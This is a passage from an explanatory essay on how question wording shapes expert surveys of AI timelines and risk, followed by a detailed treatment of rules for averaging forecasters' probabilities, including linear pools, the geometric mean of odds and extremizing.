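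However, a rough calculation shows that the instruction can't explain most of the gap. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while Adamczewski's rerun of the original analysis gave FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. If both questions describe the same event and the instruction explains the whole difference, respondents must think there is about a 60% chance that some disruption will prevent that event until mid-century, since 40% of 50% is 20%. Hardly any of them are likely to have thought the chance was that high.

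The questions asked before the FAOL question are a more plausible cause. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science and healthcare. A respondent who has just forecast that machines will not replace research mathematicians for 80 years cannot consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question did not follow such a sequence, so its respondents may not have considered the occupations that are hardest to automate.

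Respondents may also have understood "task" as something short and well specified, like the 39 tasks elsewhere in the survey, which included folding laundry and writing a history essay. Running a hospital department involves vague responsibilities that few people would call a task. Some respondents may have considered only mental tasks in one question but included physical work in the other. The phrase "full automation of labor" may have led some to imagine a world where nobody has a job, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

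Grace and colleagues tried a third approach that avoids both definitions, asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating each answer at a constant rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, but it is weak evidence because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is much easier than reaching it in all of them.

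Further experiments could separate these explanations. One randomly chosen group could answer the FAOL question without first seeing the list of occupations, and another could answer the HLMI question after naming the task they expect machines to master last. Asking some people both questions side by side would show whether the gap remains once they notice it.

### Splitting an event into parts

The list of occupations before the FAOL question is an example of unpacking, psychologists' term for naming the parts of an event instead of describing it only in general terms. The effect of unpacking on an estimate depends on whether the event requires all of its parts or only one.

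People tend to overestimate the chance that everything in a long series will go right. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if a marble drawn from a bag was red, and half the marbles in the bag were red. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back after it was drawn. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷) and the first bet's was 50%. They probably started from the 90% and adjusted too little for the number of draws. FAOL also requires success in every occupation, so making respondents think about the hardest occupations may correct some of this optimism, or it may make them too pessimistic.

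Naming the different ways an event can happen usually raises people's estimate of its probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that one group of students put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58% on average. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The correct figure was over 90%, so the separate estimates were more accurate in total. For unnatural causes, estimating each separately raised the total from 32% to 53%, which was less accurate.

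Doctors respond in the same way. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to doctors at Stanford. Some doctors assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The two figures should have been equal, because "none of the above" on the shorter list covered the three added diagnoses.

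The AI surveys contain a possible case of unpacking. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause it. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet 51% of those asked the narrower question answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the general one, and the median was 10% instead of 5%. The difference of four percentage points could be chance, since 661 people answered the narrower question and 1,321 the general one. The medians look further apart mainly because people answer in round numbers. Still, answers to the narrower question were not clearly lower, as they should have been.

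Adding detail to a question does not always change the answers. When asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research, Grace and colleagues gave all 2023 respondents four examples of such research. A random half also saw a fifth example, about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

### Very small probabilities

People have had little practice with probabilities far below 1%. *Forecasting existential risks*, the 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), describes an experiment that suggests how much this could matter. The participants were college graduates from outside the tournament, which was for experts and experienced forecasters. Some estimated the risk of human extinction in the ordinary way, as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance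 of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% with the ordinary wording and about 1 in 15 million with the wording that included the lightning example, lower by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe the gap as nearly six orders of magnitude. People who saw the lightning example thus put extinction at about one-fiftieth of the chance of being killed by lightning.

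The second group saw example odds and also answered in a different format, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered more. The lightning example may have anchored people to lower estimates. Or the percentage format may have inflated the ordinary answers, because people who think in whole percentages have no option between 0% and 1%. An experiment with four groups, testing each format with and without examples, would separate the two effects.

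If AI researchers react as the college graduates did, the median of 5% in surveys of them might stand for a tiny probability. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' FAQ. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% and 50% mean, and it would be odd if only the people who gave middling answers were confused. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely move the mean.

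She also argues that people who think about AI risk at length must eventually come across other unlikely events to compare it with. If such comparisons cut estimates as sharply as they did in the experiment, these people should give much lower figures. In 2023 their median was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown that answers in the "1 in X" form are more accurate.

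Her point about whole numbers is a convincing argument against a simple rounding error, but percentages could still make people think on the wrong scale from the start, so that 5% might just feel like "unlikely". The 9% median is hard to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Researchers' mathematical training probably makes them less suggestible than the college graduates, but the gap is so large that even a small fraction of the effect would matter. A factor of ten would turn 5% into 0.5%. A future survey could measure the effect on AI researchers by giving a random half of them the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

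### What averaging over wordings can repair

The published HLMI date of 2047, 24 years from 2023, combines the fixed-years answer (34 years) with the fixed-probabilities answer (17 years). Combining them stops the organisers from choosing whichever form gives the result they like. It also makes comparisons over time safer, provided that every round uses the same mix. Asking in both forms shows which conclusions do not depend on the wording. One is the shift towards earlier dates in 2023, since even the fixed-years figure of 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

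Averaging the results from two wordings cannot show which wording is closer to what respondents would say after careful thought. The average matches that considered answer only if the wordings shift responses by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the survey measures only the difference between the shifts. Results of 17 and 34 years are equally compatible with a considered answer of 25 years, if one wording is too early and the other too late, and with one of 50 years, if both are too early. Recruiting more respondents would make the 17 and the 34 more precise but would not help to choose between these possibilities.

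Adamczewski goes further and gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in a single forecast. Using medians instead of the original averaging method, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they prefer. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date.

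Adamczewski's evidence of selective reporting is persuasive, though the sample is small. But the combined date of 2073 makes sense only if the two questions are about the same event. If respondents took "every task" to mean something easier than "every occupation", 2073 is a forecast of neither. He acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on wording. He still thinks the answers must be combined to produce useful results, as long as the separate ones remain available. The separate dates, 2047 and 2116, are more informative because they also show how far apart the answers were.

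When probabilities are very small, the choice of averaging method can greatly change the result. The ordinary mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, or 1 in 40, as if the second answer had been zero. Another common method, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives about 1 in 17,000. The results differ by a factor of more than 400, so anyone who combines such answers has to justify the formula.

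## Rules for averaging probabilities

When experts roughly agree, the choice of formula hardly matters. If three experts give an event probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, every common formula gives about 40%. When their answers differ by a factor of a hundred, as answers about disasters often do, the choice of formula can change the result more than replacing one of the experts would.

### Four common formulas

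The linear pool is the ordinary average. If *n* experts give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. An organiser can also use unequal weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. The equal-weight average is the right probability for someone who thinks one of the experts has the correct answer but has no idea which. It also limits each expert's influence, because changing one answer between 0 and 1 can move the average by at most 1/*n*.

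With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the two middle ones. A careless or dishonest respondent has little effect on the median, but a well-informed one whose answer is far from the rest also has little effect.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The organiser sorts the answers, drops the same share from each end and averages the rest. With answers of 2%, 8%, 10%, 24% and 40%, dropping one from each end gives 14%, compared with a median of 10% and a mean of 16.8%. The organiser has to decide how much to drop, ideally before seeing the answers.

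To take the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The rationale is that evidence multiplies odds. Under Bayes' rule, a test result that is nine times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the claim's odds by nine. A drop from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about as much evidence as a drop from 50% to 9%, and the geometric mean of odds treats the two as about equally large.

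Taking the geometric mean of probabilities does not work, because the results for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. A commenter on the blog post *Aggregating forecasts* gave the example of two people who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean is 89.0%. For no rain, the probabilities are 20% and 1%, and their geometric mean is 4.5%, so the total is only 93.5%. The two people's odds of rain are 4 and 99, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain. Dividing 89.0% and 4.5% by their sum gives the same answer.

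### One panel worked through

Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%. Their odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 2/3. The product of these odds is 0.00151, and its cube root, 0.115, is their geometric mean, which converts back to a probability of 0.115/1.115, or 10.3%. The table also shows the results if the lowest answer falls to 0.02% or the highest rises to 80%.

| Rule | 2%, 10%, 40% | 0.02%, 10%, 40% | 2%, 10%, 80% |
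|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

When the lowest answer falls to 0.02%, that expert's odds fall by a factor of about 102. The mean drops by less than one percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of about 4.7, the cube root of 102. When the highest answer doubles, the mean rises by 13 points. So for unlikely events, the mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while the geometric mean of odds can change greatly with the lowest.

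Real panels often disagree less than this one. In an article on nuclear risk, Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.10%, and their geometric mean of odds gives 0.84%. The two results differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of 1.3.

### Conditions a rule might meet

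Another way to choose a rule is to list the conditions a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys the main conditions and the theorems about them.

One condition is that a rule should keep unanimous answers, so if every expert gives an event 30%, the pooled probability should be 30%. Another is that the pooled probability of an event, such as snow, should depend only on what the experts said about that event. Dietrich and List point out that nobody can then change the result for snow by adding a question about hail. A rule might also have to preserve independence. If every expert thinks that two events are independent, they should also be independent under the pooled probabilities. The last condition, called external Bayesianity, is that the result should be the same whether the experts learn evidence before or after the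 organiser pools their answers. Otherwise, as Dietrich and List note, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release the evidence.

The rules handle new evidence differently, as an example shows. Suppose one engineer gives a 10% chance that a dam has a hidden crack, and another gives 50%. An instrument then sounds an alarm. Both engineers know that it does so for 90% of cracked dams and 10% of uncracked ones, so the alarm multiplies each engineer's odds of a crack by nine.

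| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30%, then 79.4% | 50% and 90%, then 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 75% | 50% and 90%, then 75% |

Multiplying every expert's odds by nine also multiplies their geometric mean by nine, so the geometric rule gives the same answer whether the odds are multiplied before or after pooling. Averaging the experts' probabilities can give different answers depending on the order.

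The linear pool also does not preserve independence. Suppose two dams are in different valleys, and each engineer thinks that a crack in one doesn't change the chance of a crack in the other. The optimist gives each dam a 10% chance of cracking and a 1% chance that both crack. The pessimist gives 50% and 25%. The averages are 30% for each dam and 13% for both, although independent events with a 30% chance would both happen only 9% of the time. In the linear pool, a crack in the first dam suggests that the pessimist was right, which makes a crack in the second more likely.

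The geometric rule does better in this example. If an organiser applies it to the four possible combinations (both dams cracked, only the first, only the second, neither) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, each dam has a 25% chance of being cracked and the chance that both are cracked is 6.25%, as independence requires. But the rule can fail to preserve independence when the experts describe the possibilities in more detail. Suppose both engineers give each of the four combinations 25%, but disagree about which dam would be worse if both were cracked. One splits the 25% for both being cracked into 24% for the first being worse and 1% for the second, and the other reverses the figures. The geometric rule then gives each dam a 41% chance of being cracked, but the chance that both are cracked is 11.6%, well below the 16.8% that independence requires.

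Dietrich and List report a proof by Genest and Wagner that linear and geometric rules do not, in general, preserve independence between events unless one expert has all the weight. Dietrich and List do not consider this failure very serious, because experts' probabilities can make two events independent by coincidence. They would require a rule to preserve independence only where it reflects how the events are caused.

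The geometric rule can also give odd results because an event's pooled probability depends on how the other outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people each give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other gives the reverse. The pooled chance of no rain is 50% if the options are "rain" and "no rain", but rises to about 51.5% if rain is split into heavy and light. Dividing the future into more periods could change a pooled AI forecast in the same way.

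### Why no rule meets them all

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that these conflicts are unavoidable. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that keep unanimous answers and calculate each event's probability only from the experts' probabilities for that event. The theorem assumes that each expert's probabilities are consistent and that the rule turns any such set of answers into one consistent set of probabilities. Each expert's weight must be the same for every event, so an expert cannot be given more weight in her own specialty.

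In 1964 Albert Madansky proved a complementary theorem about evidence. With two experts, a linear pool gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling only if one expert has all the weight, or the two agree on how likely the evidence was or on what it implies. Elkin and Pettigrew combine the theorems to show that no rule can keep unanimous answers, treat each event by itself, give the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling, and let more than one expert influence the result.

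The median keeps unanimous answers and treats each event by itself, but it is not a linear pool. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the medians for a full set of exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/10/80. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. The LEAP panel answers a similar question about progress by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports medians for most questions but means for this one, so that the total is 100%. On average, experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress.

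The theorem does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, which has only two outcomes. For such a question, the geometric mean of odds preserves unanimous answers, depends only on the answers to that question, and gives the same result whether evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. An organiser who wants the probability of a single catastrophe can therefore have all three properties. They conflict when there are more than two outcomes whose probabilities must sum to one, such as the different decades in which human-level AI could arrive.

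It is also unclear how much weight external Bayesianity deserves. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the geoscientists Allard, Comunian and Renard consider it compelling, but questions whether it assumes ideal reasoners and overlooks what each forecaster already knew. In the dam example, neither engineer had heard the alarm and both agreed on how reliable it was, but experts who read the same AI result rarely agree on how much it should change anyone's mind.

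Elkin and Pettigrew object that evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The pessimistic engineer predicted the alarm better, having given it a 50% chance of sounding when the optimist gave it only 18%. A theorem by Howard Raiffa (1968) shows that a linear pool gives consistent results if each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Here the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to 73.5%, and the weighted average of 90% and 50% is 79.4%, the same as if the opinions had been pooled before the alarm sounded. This is a good defence of the linear pool in theory, but a survey organiser who gives everyone equal weight in every round does not make this adjustment, so the pooled figure will not change over time as one rational person's opinion would.

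The theorems don't single out the geometric rule either. Dietrich and List note that more complicated rules also preserve unanimous opinions and give the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. They conclude that linear pooling has a good procedural justification, as a fair summary of a group's opinions, but they prefer geometric pooling when the aim is accuracy and the experts share the same information. If the experts have separate evidence, even preserving a unanimous answer can be a mistake, because several independent reasons for 90% may together justify a higher figure.

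An organiser can avoid choosing an averaging rule by giving a range instead of one probability, an approach that Elkin and Pettigrew favour. For the panel above, the range would be 2% to 40%. This works for three experts, but in a survey of thousands of people the range would usually run from about 0% to 100%.

### Why linear pools are too spread out

Averaging well-calibrated forecasts usually gives an underconfident forecast. Of the two calibrated rain forecasters described earlier, one always says 50% and the other says either 90% or 10%. When the second forecaster says 90%, the average is 70%, but it rains on 90% of those days. The uninformative forecast pulls the average toward 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 75%, which is also too low.

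McAndrew and colleagues report that Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general result of this kind. If experts give calibrated probability distributions for a quantity, such as the year of an event, the linear pool of those distributions is too spread out. If each expert is instead overconfident, the extra spread may bring the pool closer to the truth.

The variance of a linear pool, a standard measure of its spread, is the sum of two parts. One is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures how unsure each expert is. The other is the variance of their central estimates (the means of their distributions) around the pooled mean, which measures how much they disagree:

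total variance = average of *σ*ᵢ² + average of (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

Here *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are expert *i*'s mean and standard deviation, and *μ* is the pooled mean. Suppose one expert expects a technology to arrive in 2035 and another expects it in 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. Their individual uncertainty adds 25 to the pooled variance, and their disagreement adds 100. The pooled standard deviation is √125, or about 11 years, more than twice what either expert gave.

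Murphy and colleagues measured the two parts in the first three LEAP surveys, which 339 experts answered in 2025. For questions about quantities, the experts usually gave a middle estimate and their 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves in a linear pool and split the pool's variance. Across all such questions, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

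A report that gives only a typical expert's range leaves out the disagreement between experts. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median lower and upper values were 9% and 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%, because it also included disagreement, which made up 47% of its variance.

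The even split is an average across questions, and the split varies between them. Disagreement explained 59% of the variance in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2027. The split also depends on the fitted curves, because the experts gave no estimates for values outside their own middle range. It does not cover yes-or-no questions, for which experts gave a single probability. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less and a quarter gave at least 81%.

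Murphy and colleagues caution that the pooled distribution may not be the most accurate forecast. If experts disagree because they know different things, someone who had all their information would give a narrower distribution. The pooled distribution may be about as wide as it should be if the experts disagree because most of them are guessing.

### Tests on real forecasts

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. The best method tested took the geometric mean of odds and pushed the result further from 50%, a correction known as extremizing.

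A later, informal test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. It also used the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, but the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
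|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best in every column, but its lead was smaller than the gain from giving recent forecasts more weight. Even the recency-weighted mean of forecasts (0.122) beat the equal-weight geometric mean of odds (0.130).

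The geometric mean of odds may have scored better partly because it usually gives results further from 50% than the mean does. That helps when the crowd is underconfident, as Metaculus forecasters were before 2020. Adjusting both rules to correct for this made their best Brier scores equal and left the geometric mean of odds ahead only on the log score. A rule can also score well by luck. For example, the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, had a Brier score of 0.128, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, because it gives lower probabilities and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that the events in the questions would happen.

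In an experiment that David Seaver reported in 1978, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general knowledge questions, and the mean of their probabilities performed about as well as the geometric mean of their odds. The participants' answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results. The forecasts in the Metaculus test ran from 1% to 99%, so neither test can show which rule is better where the choice matters most, such as when one expert says 10% and another says 0.02%.

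Which rule is better also depends on how forecasts are scored. Eric Neyman, who studies forecast aggregation, considers someone combining forecasts of 10% and 50%. Picking one of them at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. Answering 30%, the mean, improves the score by 0.04 in both cases, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under the log score, the answer that guarantees the largest improvement is 25%, which is the geometric mean of the odds expressed as a probability. Neyman suggests that people who care about the difference between 0.01% and 1% have reason to prefer both the log score and the geometric rule.

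### When the mean is safer

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds often give the example of an insider who knows that an event is very unlikely and an outsider who has only a vague idea and says 10%. If the insider says 0.1% or 0.01%, the geometric rule gives 1.0% or 0.3% respectively, while the arithmetic mean is about 5% either way. The arithmetic mean therefore seems to waste the insider's knowledge, but the example is persuasive because we already believe the insider. An organiser who knows which expert is better informed should give that expert more weight under any formula.

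Without that knowledge, an extreme answer may be overconfident. Suppose the organiser thinks there is a 90% chance that an expert who says 0.02% has good reasons for it, and a 10% chance that she has misunderstood the problem and the right figure is 20%. The organiser's probability should then be 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, a hundred times what the expert said. This is an arithmetic average, because the organiser is unsure which answer is right. When very low answers are likely to be mistakes, the linear pool is a better model than the geometric rule.

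For the panel with estimates of 0.02%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 16.7%, and the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, is 2.4%. The mean gets the better Brier score if events with estimates like these happen more than 9.5% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two results. For most of the disasters that people ask experts about, nobody has enough cases to tell which method is more accurate.

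The mean offers little protection against estimates that are far too high. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the mean is 2.1%, about twenty times the estimate given by the other nine, while the geometric mean is 0.17%. An organiser who expects some estimates to be far too low and others far too high has more reason to use the median or a trimmed mean.

Large surveys pose a more practical problem for the geometric rule, because many respondents answer 0%. A single zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever everyone else says, and if another respondent says 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, so an organiser would have to replace the zeros before applying the rule, and the result can depend heavily on the value chosen. Suppose 900 people say 10% and 100 people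 say 0%. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a pooled probability of 6.5%, and replacing them with 0.0001% gives 3.4%. The arithmetic mean, which requires no replacement, is 9%.

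## Overlapping information and shared errors

Suppose two experts start at even odds on some event and, after investigating, both estimate 70%. If they read the same leaked memo, the pooled probability should stay at 70%, because the second expert adds no new information. If they found independent clues, it should be higher. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they multiply the odds by 49/9, which gives a probability of about 84%. Every averaging rule gives 70% in both cases.

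A commenter under *Aggregating forecasts* gave a rule for experts who share some of their evidence, which is to add up each expert's evidence in log odds and subtract whatever was counted twice. Suppose two experts each start from even odds and arrive at 70%, and half of each expert's evidence comes from a common source. Together they have one and a half times as much evidence as either has alone, so the combined odds are (7/3)^1.5 to one, or a probability of 78%.

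### The partial-information model

The forecasts alone cannot show how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. Two forecasters who each see one flip land heads will therefore both say 2/3, whether they saw the same flip or different flips of the same coin. The best pooled answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones.

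Their model treats everything that could bear on an event as a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees only part of the pool and gives the correct probability based on that part. In the simplest version every forecaster sees the same fraction *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction *λ* of their evidence in common. To combine the forecasts, convert each probability to a position on the standard bell curve (70% is 0.52 standard deviations above the middle), average the positions, and multiply the average by

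*α* = *γ* √((1 − *δ*) / (1 − *γδ*)), where *γ* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*λ*)

and *n* is the number of forecasters. Suppose two forecasters each saw 30% of the evidence and both say 70%. With complete overlap, *α* is 1 and the answer stays at 70%. With half their evidence in common, *α* is 1.44 and the answer is 77%. With no overlap it is 92%, higher than the 84% above, because together they have now seen 60% of the evidence and less remains that could reverse the outcome.

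In practice nobody knows *δ* or *λ*, so Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimate them from the forecasts for each event. They take forecasts far from 50% as a sign that the forecasters are well informed, and forecasts close to one another as a sign that their information overlaps. They tried this on 123 geopolitical events, each forecast by 17 to 34 superforecasters. Their method had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the ordinary mean. They present the test as a demonstration, and the gain is small. Treating agreement as a sign of overlap is also risky, since experts with different information can arrive at the same number.

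The model does explain a pattern in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that produced these data. Extremizing generally improved the project's average forecasts, but the average of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Team members share what they know, so each forecast already reflects most of the group's evidence.

Overlap can even mean that the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to loans. Two analysts started out thinking every default rate equally likely, and each looked at two past loans. One saw two defaults and puts the chance that the next borrower defaults at 75%. The other saw one default and puts it at 50%. The average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, three defaulted and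 the right answer is 67%. If they had one loan in common, two of three defaulted and the right answer is 60%.

### How far to extremize

The usual method raises the geometric mean of the odds to a power *a*:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(*a*/*n*)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain geometric mean of odds, and larger values push the result away from 50%. In the opening example, *a* should be 1 if the experts read the same memo and 2 if they found separate clues. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) estimated *a* from their geopolitical forecasts. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the values that gave the best Brier scores ran from 1.161 to 3.921. Across that range, a pooled 70% becomes anything from 73% to 97%.

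A factor chosen because it fits past questions may do worse on new ones. In the informal Metaculus test described earlier, a power of 2.5, well inside the fitted range, barely changed the Brier score of the recency-weighted forecasts (from 0.116 to 0.115) and worsened their log score from 0.370 to 0.386.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived a factor from theory instead. They consider forecasts of a quantity, such as economic growth, by experts who share a known starting estimate. The organiser averages the forecasts and multiplies the distance between the average and the starting estimate by *d*. An imaginary adversary then chooses what each expert knows so as to make the result as bad as possible. The value of *d* with the best guarantee for *k* experts is

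*d* = *k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2) / (*k*² − *k* − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows. In their example, growth has averaged 3% a year and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.3%, and extremizing by 1.42 moves it further from 3%, to 0.6%.

The factor levels off because a fixed factor is a compromise between panels whose experts share very different amounts of evidence. If the experts' evidence is completely separate and simply adds up, the right factor is *k*, or 100 for a hundred experts. If they all have the same evidence, the right factor is 1.

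The proof also assumes, roughly, that an expert's information adds less when more is already known. This assumption can fail. Suppose two people each see one of two fair coin flips and forecast whether the coins match. Each can only say 50%. Together they would know the answer, but no formula can recover it from their forecasts.

The guarantee is also modest. Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much an estimate reduces the squared error, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. For two experts, averaging guarantees 71% of that reduction and extremizing guarantees 76%. For seven experts, the figures are 25% and 31%. For a survey of 1,580 people, extremizing guarantees less than 0.2%. Real panels should do far better than the worst case, but the theorem does not show that 1.73 is the best factor for any particular panel.

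In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Jaime Sevilla applied the factor to odds, a step the theorem does not cover, and tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. All the forecasts in this table give recent answers more weight.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, best constant factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
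| Extremized from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factor from theory did about as well as one tuned to the answers, which is good evidence that extremizing is not just overfitting, at least on Metaculus. Neyman, who read a draft, still thought the factor should come from data. In a comment on the post, one of the theorem's two authors also suspected that panels whose forecasts vary less should be extremized less, since their members probably know much the same things.

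The last row uses a different baseline, the probability from which extremizing pushes the forecast away. It replaces 50% with 36%, the share of resolved questions that had turned out "yes". This improved the Brier score by a further 0.005, as much as extremizing from 50% had. Sevilla points out that he knew the 36% only in hindsight, though the rate seemed fairly stable over time.

### The choice of baseline

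Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that a forecast's extremeness should be measured by its distance from what everyone knew beforehand, rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. The experts all start from 10%, so averaging their forecasts gives that starting point too much weight. Extremizing corrects this, but only if it moves the average away from that starting point.

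With a baseline, the formula becomes

extremized odds = baseline odds × (pooled odds / baseline odds)^*d*

Suppose a large panel's pooled probability is 10.3%, as it was for the three experts who said 2%, 10% and 40%. This corresponds to odds of 0.115. If the baseline is 50%, the baseline odds are 1, so applying a factor of 1.73 means raising 0.115 to the power of 1.73. This gives odds of 0.0236, or a probability of 2.3%. If the baseline is 1%, the pooled odds are 11.4 times the baseline odds. Raising 11.4 to the power of 1.73 gives 67, and multiplying the baseline odds of 1 to 99 by 67 gives a probability of about 40%.

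| Baseline | 10.3% after extremizing by 1.73 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 79% |

The direction changes because the same 10.3% implies evidence against the event if the experts started at 50%, and evidence for it if they started at 1%. A lower baseline gives a higher result, so an organiser who considers a disaster almost impossible in advance would have to conclude from the same answers that it is likely. Most people would sooner doubt that the experts had started from 0.1%. An organiser who can choose the baseline freely can get any result.

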